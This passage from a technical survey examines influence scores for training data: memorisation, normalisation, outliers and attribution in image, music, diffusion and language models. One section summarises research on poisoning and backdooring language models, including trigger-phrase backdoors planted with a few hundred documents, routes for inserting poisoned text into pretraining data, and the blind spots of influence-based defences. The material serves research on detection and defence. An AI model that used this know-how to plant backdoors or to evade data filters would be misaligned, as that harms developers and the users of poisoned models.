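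Pairs of images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken on the same occasion. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4. Those pairs also looked very similar, but most did not come from the same set of photographs.

Feldman and Zhang then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 paired test images, which make up less than 9% of the test set, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points of net loss overall.

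This is strong evidence against a general claim that outliers have global effects. The images with the highest memorisation values were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, so many of them are outliers in their inputs or labels. A straight line has to move everywhere to fit one such point, but a deep network has enough parameters to fit it with little change elsewhere. Global effects are therefore more likely in models with few parameters, or from points that a network still fits badly at the end of training.

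The study does not rule out a weak global effect. A training image that lowered the chance of a correct answer by 0.01 on a thousand test images would fall below the threshold on each one. Gains and losses on other test images could also cancel out in the average accuracy.

A search for long columns in the influence matrix could easily miss a memorised image. Suppose there are 10,000 test images and each score has a random error of about 0.02. The errors alone would give each column a length of about 2, and a single true influence of 0.4 would raise that only to 2.04. The largest entry in each column would be a better guide here, since 0.4 is twenty times the typical error.

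Last-layer gradients are also a poor guide to memorisation. Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by training one network on all of CIFAR-100 and then retraining only its last layer on random subsets. The number of images with a memorisation value above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The earlier layers had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class, so the last layer had little left to memorise. Many of the faster influence methods use only last-layer gradients and would probably miss these images too.

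Memorised images are not safe to delete either. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. Feldman and Zhang note that accuracy drops more for kinds of image with few examples.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who only wants to ruin a model's overall accuracy usually has to plant points that the model fits badly, and their large gradients make them fairly easy to find. An attack on a few predictions can use points that look ordinary. *TraceGuard* (2026) explains that when a model is trained on captioned images, each planted pair can seem harmless, but the pairs have to push the model in the same direction to have an effect. Checking the pairs one at a time could therefore miss all of them.

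A few hundred documents can be enough to poison a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents in the training text that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attempt with 100 documents failed, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

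The models wrote normally without the trigger, so the planted documents would probably score near zero on test prompts that lack it, however influential they are when it appears. The planted documents contained gibberish, so they were not well hidden. The experiment shows how few documents an attacker needs, but it doesn't show whether those documents could get past a filter.

Getting text into the training data also seems feasible. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could do this on a large scale through public discussion pages, even after developers filter the data they collect.

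Some defences still assume that poisoned examples must have unusually large influence. One is *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which protects models that summarise text. It averages each training example's influence scores over 1,000 clean documents and selects the highest-ranked examples for further checks. This is reasonable if the attack biases every summary, because the damage then appears on clean documents. It would be much less reliable against a backdoor, or against planted examples that the model fits as well as it fitted the handwritten zeros.

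Influence methods find only some of the poisoned data, even when the defender knows which behaviour to look for. *f-INE* (2025) describes a test in which poisoned instructions made a language model more negative about two subjects. When the test questions concerned one of these subjects, just over 60% of the poisoned instructions about it ranked in the top fifth of the training data by influence, so someone who read that whole fifth would still miss more than a third of them. An earlier method placed 44% in the top fifth, and a random ranking would place 20% there.

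Training data can be harmful even when no attacker planted it. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) examined models that began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects after being fine-tuned on insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar but secure ones with those of the models' own harmful answers. In one model, the gradient of a random insecure program was closer to those of the harmful answers than the gradient of a random secure program 86.5% of the time. In another model, the figure was only 60.4%, where chance would give 50%.

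Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a large fine-tuning dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into unsafe behaviour, and the attack's success rate fell by up to 22%. The filter worked better than asking a language model to judge each example by its content. But it needs samples of the bad behaviour to compare against, which the owner of a model with an undiscovered backdoor doesn't have.

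*GradSentry* (2026) doesn't need such samples because it examines the structure of each training example's own gradient. A layer's gradient is a matrix, and its singular values show how many directions it spreads over. In the fine-tuning experiments, poisoned examples had more evenly spread singular values than clean ones. The method requires access to the training data, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it.

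### Inputs that no trusted example explains

A defender without the training data can still examine the model's inputs as they arrive. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a small set of trusted examples on which the model is known to behave normally. They flag a new input if none of these examples can explain the model's response to it.

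To measure this, they start from the trained parameters and take many small, noisy steps nearby. At each step, they record the loss on a trusted example and the loss on the new input, using the model's original prediction as the new input's label. If the model handles both inputs the same way, the two losses should rise and fall together. The score is their correlation, averaged over the trusted examples. For images, they average within each class and take the highest class average, because a normal picture of a cat only has to resemble the trusted pictures of cats.

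This is closely related to an influence score. To a first approximation, the covariance of the two losses is

g_test^T (βH_T + γI)^-1 g_trusted,

where H_T is the Hessian of the loss on the trusted examples and β and γ control how far the steps wander. That is a damped influence function, with a trusted example in place of a training point.

Keenan and colleagues attribute the method's success to directions in which the loss on trusted examples is flat. A backdoor has to leave predictions on normal inputs unchanged, or ordinary testing would reveal it. The gradients of inputs with the trigger should therefore lie mostly along these flat directions, while those of trusted examples lie mostly along steep ones. If the separation were complete, the expression above would be zero. In practice it is incomplete, so the scores are low rather than zero.

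This argument also qualifies Dawid and colleagues' expectation that a long parameter shift along flat directions will change many test predictions. If the test points resemble the trusted examples, their average loss barely changes along those directions, so a long shift may affect only a few unusual inputs.

On a benchmark of image backdoors, Keenan and colleagues compared defences on a scale where 1 means that the defence stops an attack completely with no loss of accuracy, and 0.5 means that it achieves nothing. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. With only 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither helped much. They set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the best result, which a real defender could not do.

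The results on language models were stronger. In one test, the trigger was a user's profession, which the model had to infer from a short biography. The new method rated a random input with the trigger as more anomalous than a random normal one 98% of the time, compared with 76% for the best of four detectors that examine the model's internal activations. In another test, on a model trained to disguise its activations, the new method separated the two kinds of input perfectly, while the best alternative reached 91%. The models had 2 billion parameters in these tests and up to 8 billion in others, so the method's performance on much larger models is unknown.

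Hammoudeh and Lowd look for test points with too many strong influences, and Keenan and colleagues look for inputs with too few. These signs are compatible because the first method measures influence from the training set, which contains the poison, and the second measures it from a trusted set, which does not. In Keenan and colleagues' experiments, pictures from an unfamiliar dataset also stood apart from the trusted examples. Unlike the first method, theirs may therefore flag a legitimate but rare input, especially if the only training example like it is missing from the trusted set.

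## Should influence scores be corrected for outliers?

Barshan and colleagues argue that influence scores are less useful for explaining a single prediction when they depend on how far a training point shifts the model's parameters. A user who asks about several images and is shown the same misclassified training image each time learns little about any of them, and may trust the model less. They therefore divide each score by a measure of the training point's overall effect on the model.

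### Deriving the normalised scores

Removing any training point changes its weight by -1/n. Barshan and colleagues instead let the change in weight, ε, differ between points, and limit how much the model may change. In one version, they look for the training point that can change a given test loss most while moving the parameters a distance of at most δ.

To a first approximation, an extra weight ε on point i moves the parameters by -ε H^-1 g_i and changes the test loss by -ε g_test^T H^-1 g_i. The limit on the distance is therefore a limit on the weight:

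|ε| ≤ δ / ‖H^-1 g_i‖

The change in the loss is proportional to ε, so it is largest when ε reaches this limit. Its size is then

δ × |g_test^T H^-1 g_i| / ‖H^-1 g_i‖.

Since δ is the same for every training point, the answer is the point with the largest influence score after we divide each score by the length of that point's parameter shift.

Some directions in parameter space barely affect the predictions, but a limit on distance treats them all alike. The other version limits the average squared change in loss, using labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. As shown earlier for self-influence, this average is ε² g_i^T F^-1 g_i, where F is the Fisher information matrix. By the same argument, the largest possible change in the test loss is

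δ × |g_test^T F^-1 g_i| / √(g_i^T F^-1 g_i).

Up to a constant, this is the influence score divided by the square root of self-influence.

Each result is a cosine multiplied by a length that depends only on the test point. Dividing by the shift length gives ‖g_test‖ times the cosine between the shift and the test gradient. Dividing by the square root of self-influence gives ‖φ_test‖ times the cosine between φ_i and φ_test, where φ = F^-1/2 g.

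Suppose that H and F are both diag(4, 1) and the test gradient is (4, 1). Here are two training points, A and B, without the factor 1/n:

| Point | Gradient | Shift | Influence | Divided by shift length | Divided by root of self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 12) | (2, 12) | 20 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| B | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Point A is the outlier. Its shift is 12 times as long as B's and its influence is five times as large, but both normalised scores rank B first because B's shift lines up better with the test gradient. The cosines are 0.97 for B and 0.40 for A in the original coordinates, and 0.89 for B and 0.71 for A after the change of coordinates.

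The two normalised scores can rank the points differently. If the test gradient were (4, 2), dividing by shift length would still rank B first, by 4 to 2.6, but dividing by the root of self-influence would rank A first, by 2.5 to 2. Most of A's shift lies along the flatter axis, where a given distance changes the predictions less, so dividing by the root of self-influence penalises that shift less. An outlier can therefore still come first after normalisation.

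In least squares, dividing by shift length also cancels the error from the missing leverage factor, because that factor affects the score and the estimated shift equally.

The main drawback is the extra computation, because finding the shift length requires one linear solve per training point. For larger models, Barshan and colleagues used approximations based on K-FAC, which represents each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices.

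### TrackStar and long documents

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested normalisation on a much larger scale in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and looked for the passages that influenced its answers to 5,415 factual prompts. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each example's gradient, corrects it for curvature and scales it to unit length, which amounts to dividing it by the square root of the example's self-influence.

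They judged the results in two ways. The first was the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact, averaged over the prompts. For the second, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten retrieved passages separately, and averaged the increases in the probability of the correct answer.

| Text searched | Ranking method | Reciprocal rank | Rise in probability |
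|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | Dot product | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| | Cosine | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| | Word matching (BM25) | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| All of C4 | Dot product | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| | Cosine | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| | TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| | Word matching (BM25) | 0.687 | 0.83% |

Within each collection, the dot product and the cosine differ only in normalisation. Their results differ most on C4, whose passages vary widely in length. Without normalisation, long irrelevant passages often ranked first because their gradients tend to be large.

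The last column is strong evidence for normalising. Chang and colleagues point out that the improvement there is surprising in theory, because a passage with a large effect on everything should also have a large effect on the answer, and this measure doesn't penalise it for changing other predictions. But in this model, the passages that ranked highest before normalisation affected the answer less than those that replaced them, so a large part of their score was noise. One extra training step is still not the same as removing a passage and retraining, which would have taken too much compute.

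Passage length can distort both the dot product and the cosine. Suppose, as a simple model, that each word of a passage contributes a gradient of length 1, at right angles to the others. If no word is relevant, the passage's dot product with a random test gradient is typically proportional to √k, where k is the number of words. An irrelevant passage of 500 words then typically scores ten times as high by chance as one of five words. Now suppose that one word is relevant and its gradient lines up with the test gradient. The dot product is then 1 at any length, but the cosine is 1/√k, which is 0.45 for five words and 0.045 for 500. Normalisation therefore favours the short passage, even though both contain the same relevant word.

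Sindlinger and colleagues used unit-length gradients in all their experiments. When they searched Wikipedia for the sources of facts, 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." They think this happened because normalisation gives too much weight to a single mention in a very short text. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the search without normalisation.

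Their study also adds to the evidence on TrackStar. K-FAC was better on all four grammatical constructions they tested, TrackStar was better on facts, and the plain gradient cosine was consistently the weakest. Since all three used normalised gradients, the choice between them now depends on the curvature correction. Even the best method was poor at finding facts, with at most 35% of its top ten sentences containing both halves of the fact.

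Normalisation also didn't remove all the noise from TrackStar's own results. For a prompt about the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages repeated a notice that an entry was available only in English. Chang and colleagues suspect that many slightly relevant statements in one passage can add up to a high score.

*CompassPlay* (2026) compares the dot product and the cosine as measures of gradient agreement, which is used to help choose a model's practice problems during training. The dot product did better at first, but over the last quarter of training the cosine was ahead by 2.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem and 3.0 on unfamiliar ones. Each measure was tested in only one run, so the difference could be due to chance.

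### Timesteps in diffusion models

A gradient can also be long because of a random choice made during training, such as the timestep, or noise level, at which an image generator trains on a painting. For 50 random paintings, Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between a painting's rank by gradient length and how close its training timestep was to the one that gave it the longest gradient.

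Diffusion-ReTrac corrects influence scores by scaling the training image's gradient to unit length at each saved stage of training. It also scales the test image's gradient at each of 50 timesteps before averaging, so that no timestep dominates. The correction greatly reduced the overlap between the top-ranked images for different test images. In the model trained on 5,000 aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros, it raised the share of aeroplanes among the 200 most influential images for an aeroplane from 84% to 95%. A random selection would contain 96%, so the correction stopped the zeros from crowding out aeroplanes, but this test can't show whether the aeroplanes it ranked highest were actually the most influential.

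The correction barely affected the search for outliers by self-influence. Zeros made up 88% of the 200 highest-ranked images before it and 84.5% after it. The corrected scores can still differ between images because self-influence here compares the gradient at one training timestep with an average over many timesteps, not with itself, which would always give a cosine of 1.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that full normalisation also discards the part of a gradient's length that comes from the image itself. They tried to keep that part by measuring every image's gradient at the same timestep and normalising the images with the longest gradients least. The results fell between those of the original and corrected scores, and they did not adopt the method because they did not find the improvement convincing enough.

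Later methods have dealt with timesteps in other ways. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) scales the gradient at every timestep to unit length and adds a curvature correction. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) trains the model's internal representations to reproduce a gradient-based score, so that a search no longer needs new gradients. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses no gradients. It compares patches of the generated image with patches of the training images, and reports results close to those of gradient-based methods. This avoids the problem of gradient length, but because the score doesn't depend on the model, it can't show how an outlier affected a particular model.

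Differences between timesteps may also carry information. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) argues that a training image's relevance may vary over the steps that produce a picture. If so, a single average hides some of that variation, whether or not the scores are normalised.

### What normalised scores leave out

The uncorrected score estimates the effect of removing a training point. In the example with points A and B, removing A would raise the test loss by an estimated five times as much as removing B. The normalised scores rank B first only because they let its weight change 12 times as much as A's when dividing by shift length, and about 6 times as much when dividing by the root of self-influence. Someone could add several copies of B but could remove it only once. The derivation also assumes that the first-order approximation holds for such large changes in weight, which is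 doubtful for points with very short shifts.

An analyst who wants to repair a dataset needs to see its outliers. Dawid and colleagues recommend keeping the ordinary influence function because its sensitivity to unrepresentative points helps the analyst judge whether the model is reliable. Barshan and colleagues agree that someone whose data contain spurious points may want to see both the corrected and uncorrected rankings.

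Normalisation also raises the ranking of points that have little influence. A third training point with the gradient (0.004, 0) would have the same normalised scores as B but a thousandth of its influence. When a gradient is that short, its direction may depend more on incomplete training or compression errors than on the content of the point. Normalisation helps against poisoning because a planted example that the model has learned thoroughly can also have a short gradient, but we can't distinguish the two cases from the cosine alone.

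### Test gradients with a common direction

Normalising a training gradient does not correct for a direction that all the test gradients share. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, studied this in four music generators. They fine-tuned each on 30,000 ten-second clips, then scored every clip's influence on 480 generated pieces. They standardised the scores for each piece, then averaged each clip's scores over all the pieces. The table shows the share of the total squared score that these averages account for; the share expected by chance is about 0.2%.

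| Model | Dot product | Cosine | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, small | 10.6% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| MusicGen, large | 13.1% | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| InspireMusic, base | 36.0% | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| InspireMusic, 1.5B | 40.3% | 40.1% | 3.6% |

The cosine left the global share almost unchanged, while TRAK's curvature correction reduced it by at least two thirds. A clip's average score was only weakly correlated with the length of its gradient, with rank correlations between -0.06 and 0.15 for the dot product. The gradients of the generated pieces shared a common direction, and clips whose gradients aligned with it scored highly for nearly every piece.

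This doesn't contradict the results from C4. All the clips lasted ten seconds, so their gradients probably varied less in size than those of web passages. Normalisation can matter a great deal when gradient sizes vary. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) warns that longer video clips have larger gradients, which biases selection towards them.

The global influence in the music models was also real. Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 clips with the highest average scores and fine-tuned each model again. In every case, the generated pieces were less likely under this model than under one fine-tuned without 3,000 random clips. The clips were removed in large groups, so the result doesn't show what removing a single outlier would do.

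Han and colleagues want to use influence scores to pay musicians, so they keep the global part and report it separately. They subtract each clip's average score to find its influence on particular pieces. For unstandardised scores, this is the same as replacing g_test with g_test minus the average test gradient. The subtraction removes what the test points have in common but doesn't shorten an outlier's parameter shift, so a dataset with both problems would need both corrections.

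### Similar form, different content

Normalised gradients may also match examples by their format rather than their subject. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by rewriting questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The formats were of three kinds: yes-or-no judgements, a choice of four options, and structured text in JSON. The researchers then compared the gradients of 64 examples from each of the 35 combinations of benchmark and format.

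Because individual gradients are noisy, the average cosine between two sets of examples was divided by the typical cosine within each set. For example, an average of 0.04 between two sets with internal averages of 0.1 becomes 0.4. On this scale, different benchmarks scored about 0.4 when their answer formats belonged to the same class. The score was about 0 when the same benchmark was compared across two classes of format. This pattern held in models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters and from early training onwards.

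Kim and colleagues found a similar bias in data chosen by LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning examples by the cosine between gradients. LESS selected 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples for each of three target benchmarks. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for a multiple-choice benchmark as in the pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for a benchmark that calls for it, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for a benchmark with short answers.

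These results show that normalisation doesn't prevent matching by format. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the tests with dot products, so the results don't show whether normalisation causes it. The matches may also reflect real influence, because an example can teach a model to answer with a letter, and that may improve its benchmark score even if the subject is unrelated. Reddy and colleagues describe a case from He and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Attacks on the model then succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The chosen examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions, which a human reader would find poor explanations for the change.

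*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) provides some evidence that gradients group documents by form even before normalisation. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 ways of scoring training documents on 35 fine-tuned language models, including raw gradients, unit-length gradients and gradients corrected with the Hessian. They read documents whose raw gradients were close together and found that many shared a structure or a type of response rather than keywords. For example, refusals of unsafe requests appeared alongside statements about the model's knowledge cutoff.

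Schoenegger and Roth found that raw and unit-length gradients largely agreed on which documents were similar. In general, the scores from one gradient method predicted which of two documents another gradient method would rank higher with more than 75% accuracy, though their full rankings agreed less well. Gradient methods agreed much less with word matching or text embeddings. Normalising the gradients therefore seems to affect the results less than choosing gradients over these other methods. But Schoenegger and Roth used random samples of 1,000 documents, which contain few extreme outliers, and did not retrain any models to check which ranking was right.

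### Choosing a score by purpose

For explaining one prediction, a normalised score with a curvature correction is the better choice because it gives different examples for different predictions. TrackStar's results suggest that in large language models it also finds text with more effect on the answer. If no curvature estimate is available, the plain gradient cosine is a reasonable substitute. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) favours it because, in a comparison by Hanawa and colleagues, it best met three basic requirements: the scores depend on the trained weights, the top examples share the test point's class, and they share its subclass. But these requirements concern plausibility. Barshan and colleagues suggested a large user study of which examples people find helpful, but did not run one.

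An explanation should still mention an outlier that caused the prediction. An analyst can check for such outliers by also looking at the uncorrected ranking and, if the model is small enough, retraining without the top candidate.

For data cleaning, influence scores should keep the length of the training gradient, because a long gradient is often a sign of a wrong label. Either self-influence or uncorrected influence on trusted test points is suitable, and a person should then check the top-ranked examples. Someone looking for hidden poisoned training data should also use normalised scores.

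Removing data linked to a known bad behaviour requires only the order of the influence scores. Reddy and colleagues therefore dropped the curvature correction from their safety filter, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. Their argument is incomplete because the correction can also change the order, but models trained on the filtered data were harder to attack.

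An analyst who wants to predict the result of retraining needs the uncorrected score, with the leverage factor restored where possible. A normalised score can't predict a change in loss because normalising removes the size of the parameter shift. Storing the cosine and the shift length separately avoids having to choose between the two scores in advance. The cosine can rank examples for an explanation, the shift length can flag possible outliers, and multiplying the cosine, the shift length and the length of the test gradient together gives the original influence score.
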